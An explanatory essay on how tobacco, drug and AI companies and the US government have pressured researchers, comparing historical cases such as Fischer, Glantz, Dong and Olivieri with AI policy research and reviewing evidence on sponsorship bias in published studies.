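The US government has punished research institutions more openly than any AI company has. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, announced that it would stop supporting research on combating misinformation that could be used to restrict protected speech. It cancelled well over a thousand grants that year, many of them on diversity. The White House then proposed cutting the foundation's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress refused and gave it $8.75 billion, about 3 percent less than the year before, but researchers had spent months not knowing whether they would keep their grants.

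An August 2025 executive order directed agencies to have political appointees review new grants and to make existing ones easier to cancel. A professor seeking federal money for AI policy research now has to consider whether an appointee will dislike the topic, even if other scientists rate her proposal highly.

The administration also froze about $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard in April 2025, after the university rejected its demands on hiring, admissions and governance. In September, federal judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the freeze was unconstitutional retaliation, and the government appealed. No court has made a comparable finding about Nvidia or OpenAI. The First Amendment gave Harvard a legal remedy that a think tank wouldn't have against a company that stopped donating.

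Some researchers have faced pressure from both companies and the government. Musk's company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, threatening to bankrupt it, and lost in the trial court. In December 2025 the State Department barred the organisation's head, Imran Ahmed, and four other Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. Ahmed, a British citizen, was already living in the country as a permanent resident, so the government could threaten to deport him. He sued, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. The threat of deportation would give a foreign researcher on a temporary visa good reason to avoid a subject.

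These cases mostly concern misinformation, diversity and university politics, so they don't show that the government has punished anyone for studying chip controls. The Pentagon has also restricted its contact with think tanks, including one that studies chip smuggling. In July 2025 it stopped its officials from taking part in think-tank events. In 2026 it announced limits on its ties with several Washington think tanks, including the Center for a New American Security, which does the smuggling research, according to *Center for a New American Security*, a profile by the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch. There is no sign that the centre's work on chips prompted the limits.

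RAND has the most to lose, since the federal sources listed in its *How We're Funded* add up to about $334 million, or 71 percent of its revenue. The Air Force alone pays $55.7 million, so losing it as a customer would cost RAND 12 percent of its income. Nvidia has no comparable financial hold over RAND, and if it wanted to hurt RAND, its best chance would be to persuade officials to do so. Its reported criticism of Matheny to Senate staff could therefore worry RAND's researchers even if they had never taken money from the company.

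## How did tobacco and drug companies put pressure on researchers?

Tobacco and drug companies demanded researchers' files, complained to their employers, threatened to sue them and lobbied Congress to stop their funding. Lawsuits and official inquiries later forced the companies to release many internal documents, which leave little doubt about much of this. Nobody has obtained similar documents from Nvidia. The older cases are still useful because they show how executives discussed their critics in private and how universities reacted.

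### How the papers came out

In 1994 someone leaked a few thousand of a cigarette company's internal documents to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. Four years later the industry had to release millions more under its settlement with the attorneys general of 46 states, according to *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016).

Drug companies never had to open their files on the scale that tobacco companies did. Their internal documents came out one case at a time, when patients sued or a congressional committee asked for them. Senate staff who investigated the diabetes drug Avandia reviewed more than 250,000 pages, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley, Baucus Release Committee Report on Avandia*.

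Tobacco companies may have destroyed other documents. The surviving files are excellent evidence of what happened to particular researchers, but they don't show how many critics the companies left alone.

### The tobacco industry's own research programme

In 1954, as evidence grew that smoking caused lung cancer, the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how Hill persuaded the executives to fund science instead of shunning it, so that they could encourage doubt about whether smoking caused disease. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

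A board of scientists reviewed the council's ordinary grants, and many of the recipients did respectable work. But the companies' lawyers picked a separate set of "special projects" that bypassed the board, favouring researchers whose results or testimony might help the companies in court. In a 1988 memo, Sharon Boyse of British American Tobacco described how Philip Morris planned to run its research on secondhand smoke. She wrote that lawyers would "filter" the work to remove sensitive areas, and she questioned whether they should be so involved in basic scientific decisions.

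This was a deliberate form of the selection that Holman and Bruner describe, and it didn't require threats. It also gave the companies paid experts to use against critics. In 1991 Glantz and a colleague published an estimate that secondhand smoke killed about 53,000 American nonsmokers a year, and the journal *Circulation* printed three critical letters in response. The industry was behind all three, but only one disclosed it. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, paid a biochemist $3,867 for another letter, which the journal rejected.

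The 1998 settlement closed the council and two other industry bodies. In 2006 a court barred American tobacco companies from re-creating them, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

### R.J. Reynolds and the Joe Camel studies

In December 1991, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) published three studies of Joe Camel, the cartoon that R.J. Reynolds used to advertise Camel cigarettes. Paul Fischer, a professor at the Medical College of Georgia, led one of them. His team tested 229 children aged three to six and found that nearly all the six-year-olds recognised the camel, about as many as recognised the Disney Channel's logo.

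The following March, Reynolds served Fischer with a subpoena in a California lawsuit about missing health warnings on Camel caps and T-shirts. He wasn't a witness in the case, and the complaint didn't mention his study. *Science and Subpoenas* (Fischer, 1996) recounts that the company demanded all his drafts, notes and letters, and the children's names and telephone numbers, although he had promised their parents confidentiality. A spokeswoman said Reynolds wanted to contact the families because other scientists had invented studies. Some scientists do invent studies, but independent scientists could have checked Fischer's work without giving a cigarette company the names of small children. The trade magazine *Advertising Age*, which had also doubted the findings, commissioned its own study and confirmed within five months that the campaign reached children.

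Fischer beat the subpoena, but his own college then made him hand over his files. The college had refused to give him a lawyer, so he hired one, and two Georgia courts ruled in his favour. Two weeks after the second ruling, in February 1993, a college lawyer told a local newspaper that the college hadn't supported him because it thought Georgia's public-records law would have forced it to release the files anyway. Reynolds' lawyers had assumed that the law didn't cover the files, but they now used it to request them, and Fischer had 48 hours to comply. The college's lawyer indicated that the college would suspend him if he refused, and its president warned that the state attorney general would have him arrested.

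Fischer gave the files to the court for safekeeping. The college and the attorney general then supported Reynolds' attempt to get them. Fischer resigned that December and went into private practice. In July 1994 a judge released the files, and Reynolds had them before Fischer heard about the decision, so he couldn't usefully appeal. By then Reynolds had agreed to let him remove the children's names. This is Fischer's account, but he cites court orders and letters for most of it.

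Joseph DiFranza, who led another of the studies, did hand over his records. They included a letter in which he hoped to find "a couple of smoking guns to bring to the national media", and Reynolds gave it to the press as proof of bias. A paid consultant to Reynolds also wrote to both men's universities alleging fraud. The Georgia college didn't respond, but the University of Massachusetts held misconduct hearings on DiFranza before clearing him. His letter was a fair reason to check his methods carefully, and Reynolds could have done that by repeating the study. Fischer thought repeating his own study would have taken several weeks and cost a few thousand dollars.

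Documents from the California lawsuit later made Reynolds' complaints look worse. In one from 1973, a senior Reynolds researcher wrote that "we must get our share of the youth market".

Some demands for research files do less damage. By January 2002, tobacco companies had subpoenaed at least ten American campuses, and only North Carolina State University had let them inspect documents, according to The Daily Tar Heel (2002). Nobody there had to protect children's names or pay for a personal lawyer, and a university official said that most of the material was already public and that she saw no "real threat to academic freedom".

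### The campaign against Stanton Glantz's grant

In 1994 the National Cancer Institute (NCI), a federal agency, awarded Glantz $598,686 over three years to study tobacco policy. In one of the project's five parts, he planned to compare cigarette companies' donations to state legislators with the legislators' votes.

*Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research* (Landman and Glantz, 2009) draws on about 500 industry documents about Glantz. It describes a Philip Morris plan titled "Action Plan: Scientists", in which Glantz was the only researcher named. The company proposed to embarrass scientists with advertisements, write to their deans and get allies in Congress to show government agencies that "funding sloppy tobacco research is no longer 'cost-free'". It wanted credible third parties to do much of this, to draw less attention to its own role.

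In March 1995 a group called the 130/10 Club attacked the grant in a newspaper advertisement. Its organiser ran a smokers' group that Philip Morris supported, though the company denied any involvement. That August the House of Representatives passed a spending bill, and a House committee wrote in the accompanying report that this kind of research didn't belong at the NCI. In a memo soon afterwards, Philip Morris asked who in the Senate could "push what we got in the House".

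Glantz found out because a staff member's sister was an intern for a member of the committee. Health charities and prominent doctors protested, and the campaign mostly failed. In April 1996 the NCI's director told Congress that the agency had stopped paying for the study of donations, but it moved the money to other parts of the grant. The American Cancer Society gave Glantz $74,000, about 12 percent of the original grant, to finish the donations study.

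In July 1997 a group called Californians for Scientific Integrity sued the University of California over another of his studies, which had found that smoking bans didn't reduce restaurants' revenue. A public relations firm had created a smokers' organisation for Philip Morris, and the head of that organisation had recruited the group's members by mail, promising that it would cost them nothing. The university called the lawsuit an attempt to "intimidate and silence a bothersome critic". A court dismissed it that November, but staff had spent a lot of time answering the group's demands.

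Landman and Glantz acknowledge that readers may suspect them of bias, since Glantz was writing about himself. Some of the events they match to Philip Morris's plan, including critical letters from 1991, also happened before the company wrote it. The memos about Glantz's funding are much better evidence, because in them the companies' own staff discussed how to end it. Landman and Glantz warn that such attacks could have a chilling effect on other scientists, especially at small institutions, but they don't identify anyone who dropped a study.

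Some of Glantz's opponents say he behaved badly too. James Enstrom co-wrote a 2003 study, partly funded by the tobacco industry, that found no significant link between secondhand smoke and deaths. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, he accuses Glantz of spending years making false attacks to discredit him. Even if that accusation is unfair, researchers who expect fierce criticism from colleagues may hold back too.

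### Contracts that gave the company control

Synthroid, a pill for people with an underactive thyroid, dominated an American market worth $600 million a year. In 1987 the drug's manufacturer, which Boots soon took over, asked Betty Dong, a pharmacist at UCSF, to compare Synthroid with three competing products. Both sides expected Synthroid to do best. The contract Dong signed in 1988 barred her from publishing anything without the company's written consent.

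She assumed the clause was routine, and clauses like it were common. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997) cites a study of university research centres in which 35 percent of agreements with industry let the sponsor delete information before publication.

By the end of 1990 Dong had found that all four products were bioequivalent, meaning they delivered the hormone into the blood at about the same rate and in the same amount. Boots spent the next four years attacking her study and sent its complaints to UCSF's chancellor and every vice-chancellor. Two university investigations found only minor faults, and a department chairman called the company's behaviour "harassment". *JAMA* accepted her paper and scheduled it for 25 January 1995. She withdrew it twelve days before that date because the university had told her it wouldn't defend her if Boots sued.

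Boots was selling its drug business at the time, which the chemical company BASF bought that March for $1.4 billion and merged into its subsidiary Knoll. Boots also hired investigators to look for conflicts of interest among Dong's team, who had none. Boots employees then published Dong's data without acknowledging her, reached the opposite conclusion and listed 18 "major study limitations". One of these employees was an associate editor of the journal that printed their article.

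Knoll relented in November 1996, after the *Wall Street Journal* published an exposé and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that the company had promoted Synthroid illegally. *JAMA* published Dong's paper on 16 April 1997, more than six years after she finished the study and almost 27 months after the original publication date. Her team calculated that patients and insurers would save $356 million a year if half of all prescriptions were for generic versions. At that rate, the last 27 months of delay cost them about $800 million. The *Los Angeles Times* (1997) put the cost at more than $2 billion, which makes sense if it counted from 1990. Both figures are probably too high, because doctors wouldn't have switched so many patients at once.

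Knoll's president, Carter Eckert, said he had stopped "a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk". Rennie, an editor at *JAMA* and therefore not neutral, admitted that individual patients' levels of one important hormone had differed between products. Doctors had some reason to be careful about switching patients, but Knoll could have made that point in a letter to the journal, as it eventually did. Four months after the paper appeared, the Daily Bruin (1997) reported that Knoll had tentatively settled the lawsuits that followed.

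The American Thyroid Association, which received more than 60 percent of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, had considered asking the company to allow publication but narrowly voted against it. The association hadn't been able to read the unpublished paper, which was a respectable reason for not getting involved, but Rennie thought its dependence on Knoll had weakened its moral authority.

In Toronto, a drug company's control over publication raised concerns about patients' safety. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from people who need regular transfusions. Her 1993 contract with the drugmaker Apotex let the company control information from one of her trials until a year after the trial ended. The University of Toronto's policy allowed this.

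In early 1996 Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, and the chair of the hospital's ethics board directed her to inform the people in her trials. On 24 May, Apotex ended both trials and warned her of legal consequences if she told patients or anyone else. She told the patients anyway. In February 1997 she identified a second possible danger, liver scarring, and reported that too. She had presented some results at a scientific meeting in 1996, but her full paper didn't appear until August 1998.

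CAUT, the association of Canadian university teachers, commissioned a committee of inquiry into the case. The committee reported in 2001 that Apotex had acted against the public interest and that the hospital and university had wrongly failed to defend Olivieri effectively. In 1998 the university had agreed in principle to accept $20 million from Apotex, plus $10 million for its teaching hospitals, towards a new research centre. The next year the university's president, Robert Prichard, wrote to the Canadian prime minister at Apotex's request to oppose drug-patent rules that would have hurt the company. He later apologised to the university for the letter.

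The hospital's own earlier review had faulted Olivieri. Arnold Naimark, who led the review, had been president of the University of Manitoba when Apotex donated to it, according to *The Greatest Academic Scandal of Our Era*. The 2001 committee found that Naimark had relied on incorrect testimony, some of it from Gideon Koren, Olivieri's colleague, whose research Apotex funded. Koren had also sent anonymous letters disparaging Olivieri and her supporters, and confessed only after DNA evidence identified him. CAUT's *Report Vindicates Dr. Nancy Olivieri* adds that Apotex used the hospital's actions against her to defend its drug.

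Ontario's medical regulator also cleared Olivieri. This matters because CAUT had taken her side, so its own inquiry might look partial. Apotex said all along that this was a scientific disagreement, and regulators did later approve deferiprone for limited groups of patients, in Europe in 1999 and in the United States in 2011. The committee answered that a doctor with reasonable grounds to suspect a risk must tell her patients, even if other experts disagree. Olivieri and four colleagues settled with the university and hospital in November 2002, according to CAUT's *Olivieri Wins Settlement*.

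### The job offer that Toronto withdrew

In May 2000 Toronto's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health offered the British psychiatrist David Healy a job running one of its clinics and a professorship at the University of Toronto. On 30 November he gave a lecture at the centre that criticised the drug industry, and a week later the centre withdrew the offer. Healy had also argued for years that Prozac, Eli Lilly's antidepressant, made some patients suicidal. CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reported that Lilly had given more than $1.5 million to the centre's $10 million fundraising drive and had recently paid for another $1.3 million of research there.

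The centre's president, Paul Garfinkel, said the money had nothing to do with it. He said Healy had expressed "extreme views" that shocked his future colleagues, although Garfinkel hadn't attended the lecture or heard a recording. The centre knew what Healy thought about Prozac when it made the offer. It said his views had since changed, which Healy denied.

No public document shows that Lilly asked for anything. The teachers' association CAUT conceded in *Academic Freedom in Jeopardy at Toronto* that the university's denial of pressure from Lilly "may well be true", but objected to the decision whatever its cause. Healy sued, and under a settlement in April 2002 the university made him a visiting professor, according to CAUT's *'A Complete Vindication' for David Healy*. TES's *Toronto settles in academic freedom battle* (2002) reported that he also accepted assurances that drug companies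 had played no part.

The centre may still have been thinking about its donors. Healy has pointed out that Lilly stopped funding the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, after he published an article on much the same subject. An administrator who knew this would have had reason to worry about funding even if Lilly never contacted the centre. Joan Donovan's complaint about Harvard raises the same possibility, and the evidence is similarly inconclusive.

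### Calls to superiors and threats to sue

In 1999 John Buse, a diabetes specialist at the University of North Carolina (UNC), said at two medical conferences that Avandia might increase the risk of heart problems. The drug's maker was SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GlaxoSmithKline in 2000. The Senate Finance Committee's *The Intimidation of Dr. John Buse and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2007) quotes company emails from June 1999 titled "Avandia Renegade". Executives discussed suing Buse and complaining to his superiors. One noted that "we don't really do too much work at UNC to make any threats". So at least one executive had considered whether the company could use its research funding to put pressure on the university.

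Tachi Yamada, the company's head of research, called Fred Sparling, who had chaired Buse's department. Three days later Buse wrote to Yamada, "Please call off the dogs." He signed a letter the company had drafted, which qualified his remarks. Company staff called it his "retraction letter" and discussed his position with a firm assessing the drug for investors. The firm agreed to remove a question mark about heart risks from its assessment.

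Buse later told a colleague that he had been intimidated and was embarrassed "to have caved in". But he still wrote to the head of the FDA about his concerns in March 2000, and a few months later he asked the company to help pay for a medical education programme. He was candid in private but cautious in public, so an outsider who saw only his public statements might have thought he had changed his mind.

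GSK said it could perhaps have handled its dealings with Buse "better" but otherwise denied wrongdoing, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *GlaxoSmithKline Tried to Silence the Scientist Who Exposed the Dangers*. It was reasonable for the company to ask about Buse's motives, because he had consulted for the maker of a competing drug. Yamada told Buse that he had called Sparling to educate himself. That is hard to believe, because Yamada had just listed suing Buse as one of the company's options.

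In 2007 FDA scientists estimated that Avandia had caused about 83,000 additional heart attacks. But in 2013 the agency lifted most of its restrictions on the drug, after a new review of a large trial did not confirm the danger. Senate Finance Committee staff had suggested that listening to Buse could have prevented some of those heart attacks, which now looks too confident. Buse's question was still reasonable, and the company should have answered it with data instead of calling his superior.

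Gurkirpal Singh of Stanford University told the same committee in 2004 that Merck had complained to his superiors after he asked for data on its painkiller Vioxx. He said the company warned him that it would make his life very difficult if he persisted. Merck withdrew Vioxx that year over the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

*Court hears how drug giant Merck tried to “neutralise” and “discredit” doctors* (Moynihan, 2009) reports that in 2009 a lawyer for Australian patients read out in court extracts from Merck's plans to "neutralise" or "discredit" influential doctors. *Civil suit on Vioxx uncovers fake articles* (6abc, 2009) describes a list of physicians with "anti-Merck" views. "Neutralise" might have meant winning a doctor over with information or consulting fees, but "discredit" is hard to interpret innocently. The list shows what somebody at Merck wanted to do, but not what happened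 to each doctor on it.

### Why universities gave in

The Toronto institutions had donations to protect, but donations don't explain every failure. Fischer doesn't mention any gift from Reynolds to the Medical College of Georgia, whose lawyers seem to have worried mainly about the public-records law. UCSF feared having to pay damages for breaking a contract. A university's lawyers work for the university, and its safest course may be to leave the researcher to defend herself.

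Colleagues don't always help either. Rennie suspected that some of Dong's colleagues kept quiet because they hoped for drug-company money or feared that the dispute would drive sponsors away. Many also thought the dispute was her own fault because she had signed the contract.

The University of California abandoned Dong in January 1995 but defended Glantz in 1997. The university was the defendant in Glantz's case, he hadn't signed a contract that gave anyone a veto, and the Dong affair had just embarrassed the university in the national press. Still, a researcher there in the mid-1990s would have had trouble predicting whether the university would defend her or leave her to pay her own legal bills.

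### How well does the comparison fit AI policy?

Most of these methods have some counterpart in AI, but the AI cases are generally milder or less well documented.

| Method | Tobacco or drug case | Nearest AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Control over publication | Boots used its contract to stop Dong's paper | Anthropic could have vetoed one METR review but didn't |
| Demand for files | Reynolds pursued Fischer's files for over two years | OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, but apparently never asked a court to enforce its demands on Encode |
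| Complaint to an employer | SmithKline Beecham called Buse's superior | Nvidia reportedly complained about a Commerce Department staff member |
| Attack on public funding | Tobacco companies lobbied against Glantz's grant | Nvidia reportedly criticised the president of RAND, but nobody has reported that it tried to cut RAND's contracts |
| Decision by an institution with no proven request | Toronto withdrew Healy's job offer | Harvard closed Donovan's project |

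Glantz's case is the closest to that of a think-tank analyst, because he was studying policy. His critics asked why the National Cancer Institute was paying for research on politicians, which was as fair a question as why RAND was helping to pay for a Commerce Department job. Only internal papers revealed that the tobacco companies cared less about the institute's proper role than about getting rid of Glantz's research.

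The tobacco comparison is misleading about the science, though. By the 1990s nobody could seriously doubt that smoking killed people, so it is hard to see the industry's attacks as honest disagreement. But whether selling H20 chips to China harms American security is still an open question, and Nvidia may be right. The drug cases are a better comparison because experts disagreed about Avandia and deferiprone for years. A company can be wrong to threaten a researcher even if she turns out to be mistaken.

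Unfair pressure is also easier to recognise in a clinical trial than in AI policy research. Dong and the company had agreed on her methods in advance, so UCSF could check whether she had followed them. An analyst estimating how many chips smugglers moved last year has to make assumptions, and a company that attacks them may be bullying her or improving her estimate. Olivieri also had a duty to warn her patients, and an ethics board told her to do so. A chip analyst has no such duty or instruction, so she can drop a paper without breaking any rule. The drug cases are more relevant to evaluators such as METR, which also depend on a company for information about the product they are assessing.

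Documents may take years to appear. Forty years passed between the founding of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and the 1994 leak, and eight between Yamada's phone call and the Senate report. Steven Adler described researchers' fear of Nvidia only in autumn 2025, so the lack of documents since then is weak evidence that nothing happened. But incriminating emails may not exist. People remember these tobacco and drug companies because their files were so damaging, and companies that behaved well don't become famous for it. The old cases make the rumours about Nvidia somewhat more plausible, because they show that large companies sometimes do such things, but they aren't evidence of what Nvidia did.

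Companies may also need less pressure to influence AI policy, because decisions come quickly. Boots had to hold up Dong's paper for years to protect Synthroid's sales. The American government reversed its halt on H20 exports in July 2025, after only three months. A paper on the chip delayed from June to August would have missed the decision, and a company could cause that delay just by asking for another round of comments.

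## Does a sponsor's money change what researchers conclude?

In medicine, studies funded by a product's manufacturer favour the product more often than other studies do. The best evidence, from trials of psychiatric drugs, suggests that companies cause much of this difference, mainly by leaving disappointing trials unpublished. In technology, researchers have measured how many academics have ties to companies and how few disclose them, but know much less about whether those ties change anyone's conclusions. None of these studies examined papers on AI policy or export controls.

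Sponsorship bias is a systematic difference between the findings of research funded by an interested party and those of other research. It can come from pressure or from selection, as in Holman and Bruner's model.

### Reviews of passive smoking

The most extreme result concerns tobacco. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health. Review articles summarise existing research, so the reviewers could all draw on much the same studies. Barnes and Bero expected the reviews that found no harm to be of lower quality, less often peer reviewed and more often written by people with ties to tobacco companies, but only the ties were associated with a review's conclusion. Bero writes in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that the reviews that found no harm were "about 90 times more likely" to have tobacco funding.

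Bero and colleagues studied the proceedings of eleven symposia on passive smoking. Tobacco companies or their affiliates had sponsored six of them. Of the 297 symposium articles, 46 percent agreed with the industry that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 20 percent of a sample of 100 journal articles. Only 22 percent of the symposium articles disclosed who had funded them, compared with 60 percent of the journal articles.

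Bero had grants from the American Cancer Society, so the industry could ask whether her funders had influenced her. It could also fairly object that the independent reviews may overstate the danger of passive smoking, because journals prefer statistically significant results. But every reviewer had to work with the same journals, so this preference can't easily explain why reviewers with tobacco money reached a different conclusion.

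### Risk ratios and odds ratios

Bero's "90 times" is almost certainly a ratio of odds, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of percentages. The two can differ widely, as figures from medicine show. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, Siena and colleagues (2023) counted how many of 409 industry-funded trials favoured the sponsor's product.

| Who paid | Favoured the product | Did not | Share in favour | Odds in favour |
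|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry alone | 279 | 24 | 279/303 = 92.1% | 279/24 = 11.6 |
| Industry and others | 85 | 21 | 85/106 = 80.2% | 85/21 = 4.0 |

The risk ratio divides one share by the other: 92.1/80.2 = 1.15. (Medical researchers use "risk" for the share of cases with a given result, good or bad.) The odds ratio divides the odds: 11.6/4.0 = 2.9. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Trials funded by industry alone were 15 percent more likely to favour the product, but their odds of doing so were almost three times as high. The two ratios are close only when the result is rare, and here most trials in both groups favoured the product.

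An odds ratio of 90 is still very large. It would arise, for example, if 90 percent of the reviews that found no harm had tobacco funding (odds of 9), compared with about 9 percent of the others (odds of 0.1). The risk ratio would then be about 10.

Secondhand reports often don't specify whether a figure is a risk ratio or an odds ratio. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, cite a 2007 analysis in which nutrition studies fully funded by industry were seven times more likely to reach favourable conclusions than independent studies. If that were a risk ratio, at most one in seven of the independent studies could have been favourable. That seems too low, so the figure is probably an odds ratio too.

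### Drug and device studies

The broadest evidence comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Bero and three colleagues. The review combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

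Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.17 to 1.37, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51), but the reviewers considered this evidence weaker.

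Sponsored studies were also less likely to have conclusions that matched their results (risk ratio 0.83). Some of the bias may therefore enter when researchers write up a study, after they have collected good data.

The sponsored studies did better than the others on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment) and about as well on the other standard quality checks. A policymaker who screened studies only for technical quality would therefore probably miss the bias.

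Some studies have found no significant effect. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibres meant to improve digestion. Of the 40 trials with industry funding, 32 (80 percent) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 7 of the 11 (64 percent) that had declared other funding. The risk ratio of 1.26 is almost the same as in the Cochrane review, but with only 11 independent trials, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The study is too small to be good evidence that funding made no difference.

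### The same drugs under different sponsors

A drug company could get more favourable results without influencing any researcher. It might pay only for trials of drugs it already has good reason to think will work, or it might hire better scientists. Leuz, Malani and colleagues found in *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* that authors with ties to drug companies did tend to be of higher quality.

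*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) rules out some of these explanations by comparing trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different funders tested the same pairs of drugs. Wyeth, for example, made the antidepressant Effexor and funded 14 trials that compared it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Wyeth's choice of drug or competitor can't explain that difference, because both were the same in every trial.

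The clearest example of her calculation is paroxetine, another antidepressant. In trials involving its manufacturer, 47 percent of patients on paroxetine responded to treatment, compared with 31 percent on a placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25 and 23 percent, an advantage of 2 points. The manufacturer's involvement was therefore associated with an extra 14 points of apparent benefit.

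Oostrom found that sponsorship made a drug look 0.17 standard deviations more effective across 509 published trials. She used standard deviations so that she could combine results from different psychiatric scales. On average, a drug outperformed the weakest treatment in its trial by 0.35 standard deviations, so the sponsorship effect was about half that size. She also found that companies funded more effective drugs and tested them against weaker competitors, but these choices explained only part of the gap between sponsored and unsponsored research.

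The rest seems to come mostly from which results companies publish. Dosage, length of treatment and patients' characteristics explained only about 4 percent of the effect, though that estimate was very uncertain. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials, and adding them reduced the effect by 20 percent. Many more trials appeared to be missing, based on a public registry. If those resembled the unpublished trials she had, including them would remove about 50 to 90 percent of the effect. That range is rough because nobody knows what the missing trials found.

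The effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. Registration makes it harder to hide a failed trial. Other transparency rules changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

### How honest data can mislead

Even if every published trial in Oostrom's sample were completely honest, doctors would still overestimate the drugs because they wouldn't see the failed trials. Tobacco companies also withheld unfavorable results. Philip Morris owned a research laboratory in Germany, and Bero describes how it didn't publish studies showing that smoke from a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales.

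Sponsors can also choose which questions researchers study. In 1988 three tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, and 70 percent of its peer-reviewed projects examined pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Studying those pollutants is reasonable, but a reader of the center's work would have learned more about their dangers than about those of cigarettes.

The choice of comparison matters at least as much in policy research, where there is no placebo group. Suppose, to invent an example, that Chinese companies' computing power grew by 90 percent in the year before a new export control and by 60 percent in the year after, when American companies' grew by 150 percent. One analyst could report that China kept growing despite the rule, another that its growth rate fell by a third, and another that it fell further behind the United States. All three would be correct. Nvidia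 would probably prefer to fund the first, and a foundation that favours strict controls would prefer one of the others.

### Industry ties in computer science

Studies of technology research have mostly counted ties between academics and companies. For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) checked the websites and CVs of the computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from 14 large technology companies, including Nvidia and OpenAI. They named the study after Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit scientists.

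Abdalla and Abdalla could determine the funding of 149 professors, and 77 of them (52 percent) had received money from at least one of the companies. They couldn't determine it for another 118, so the true share could be anywhere from 29 percent, if none of those 118 had taken any, to 73 percent, if all of them had. When they also counted past jobs and support during doctoral study, the share among professors with known histories rose to 84 percent. That definition is very broad, since it would include someone who had a summer internship twenty years ago.

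They were most concerned about professors who had published on AI ethics. Of the 33 with known funding, 19 (58 percent) had taken company money, the same share as among the AI professors as a whole (48 of 83). These figures are consistent with the simpler explanation that companies were paying for AI research in general, and they don't indicate that companies were singling out ethicists.

The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covers publications only up to April 2020, before ChatGPT existed. It also didn't measure whether the funded professors reached different conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged that they couldn't prove companies meant to influence anyone, but argued that the money would distort research regardless of intent.

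### Undisclosed ties in social media research

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, a more recent study by Joseph Bak-Coleman and three colleagues, checked whether researchers disclose such ties. The team examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their employees within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

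Bak-Coleman and colleagues found such ties for 49 percent of the papers, but a reader could have identified a tie from the paper in only 20 percent. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie. Academic editors with recent ties handled about a third of the papers whose editor could be identified, and none of those papers disclosed the editor's tie.

Some of the authors may have followed the rules as they understood them. The definition is broad enough to include someone who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher and then studied Twitter. But the study probably missed a lot of company funding. When the team compared public records with editors' CVs, the records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

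Most authors had no company ties, but the 10 percent with the most ties accounted for 79 percent of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Papers with ties received about twice as much attention as the others, so a small group of researchers may have had a large effect on what policymakers read.

Authors with industry ties wrote an unusually large share of the papers on how users spread misinformation, and few of those on how the platforms work. This suits the companies because it directs attention to users' behaviour. But the team couldn't tell whether company money had changed researchers' interests or had gone to researchers whose interests already suited the companies. They also compared topics rather than findings, so the study doesn't show that industry-linked authors reached conclusions more favourable to Facebook than others who studied the same question.

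### Do readers allow for a sponsor's interest?

Sponsorship would do less harm if readers discounted sponsored work by the right amount. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) asked economists and members of the American public how much they trusted papers with and without conflicts of interest. The conflicts could be financial, professional or ideological. A conflict reduced trust by 28 percent on average. From this, the researchers estimated that readers value a conflicted paper at 61 percent of an otherwise identical paper without a conflict.

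These figures measure perceived bias rather than actual bias in the papers, but they suggest that contract terms affect trust. According to Chicago Booth's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research*, trust fell by about half when a company that supplied data had the right to review the results, and rose by 12 percent when the company had explicitly waived that right. An economist who accepts the publication review in OpenAI's 2026 research programme might lose credibility even if OpenAI changes nothing in the paper.

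Readers can't allow for a financial tie they don't know about. According to an opinion piece in ProMarket, a publication about competition and corporate power, economists have to disclose a financial interest only if a source has paid them more than $10,000 over three years. Under that rule, someone who received $3,000 a year from a chipmaker wouldn't have to disclose it.

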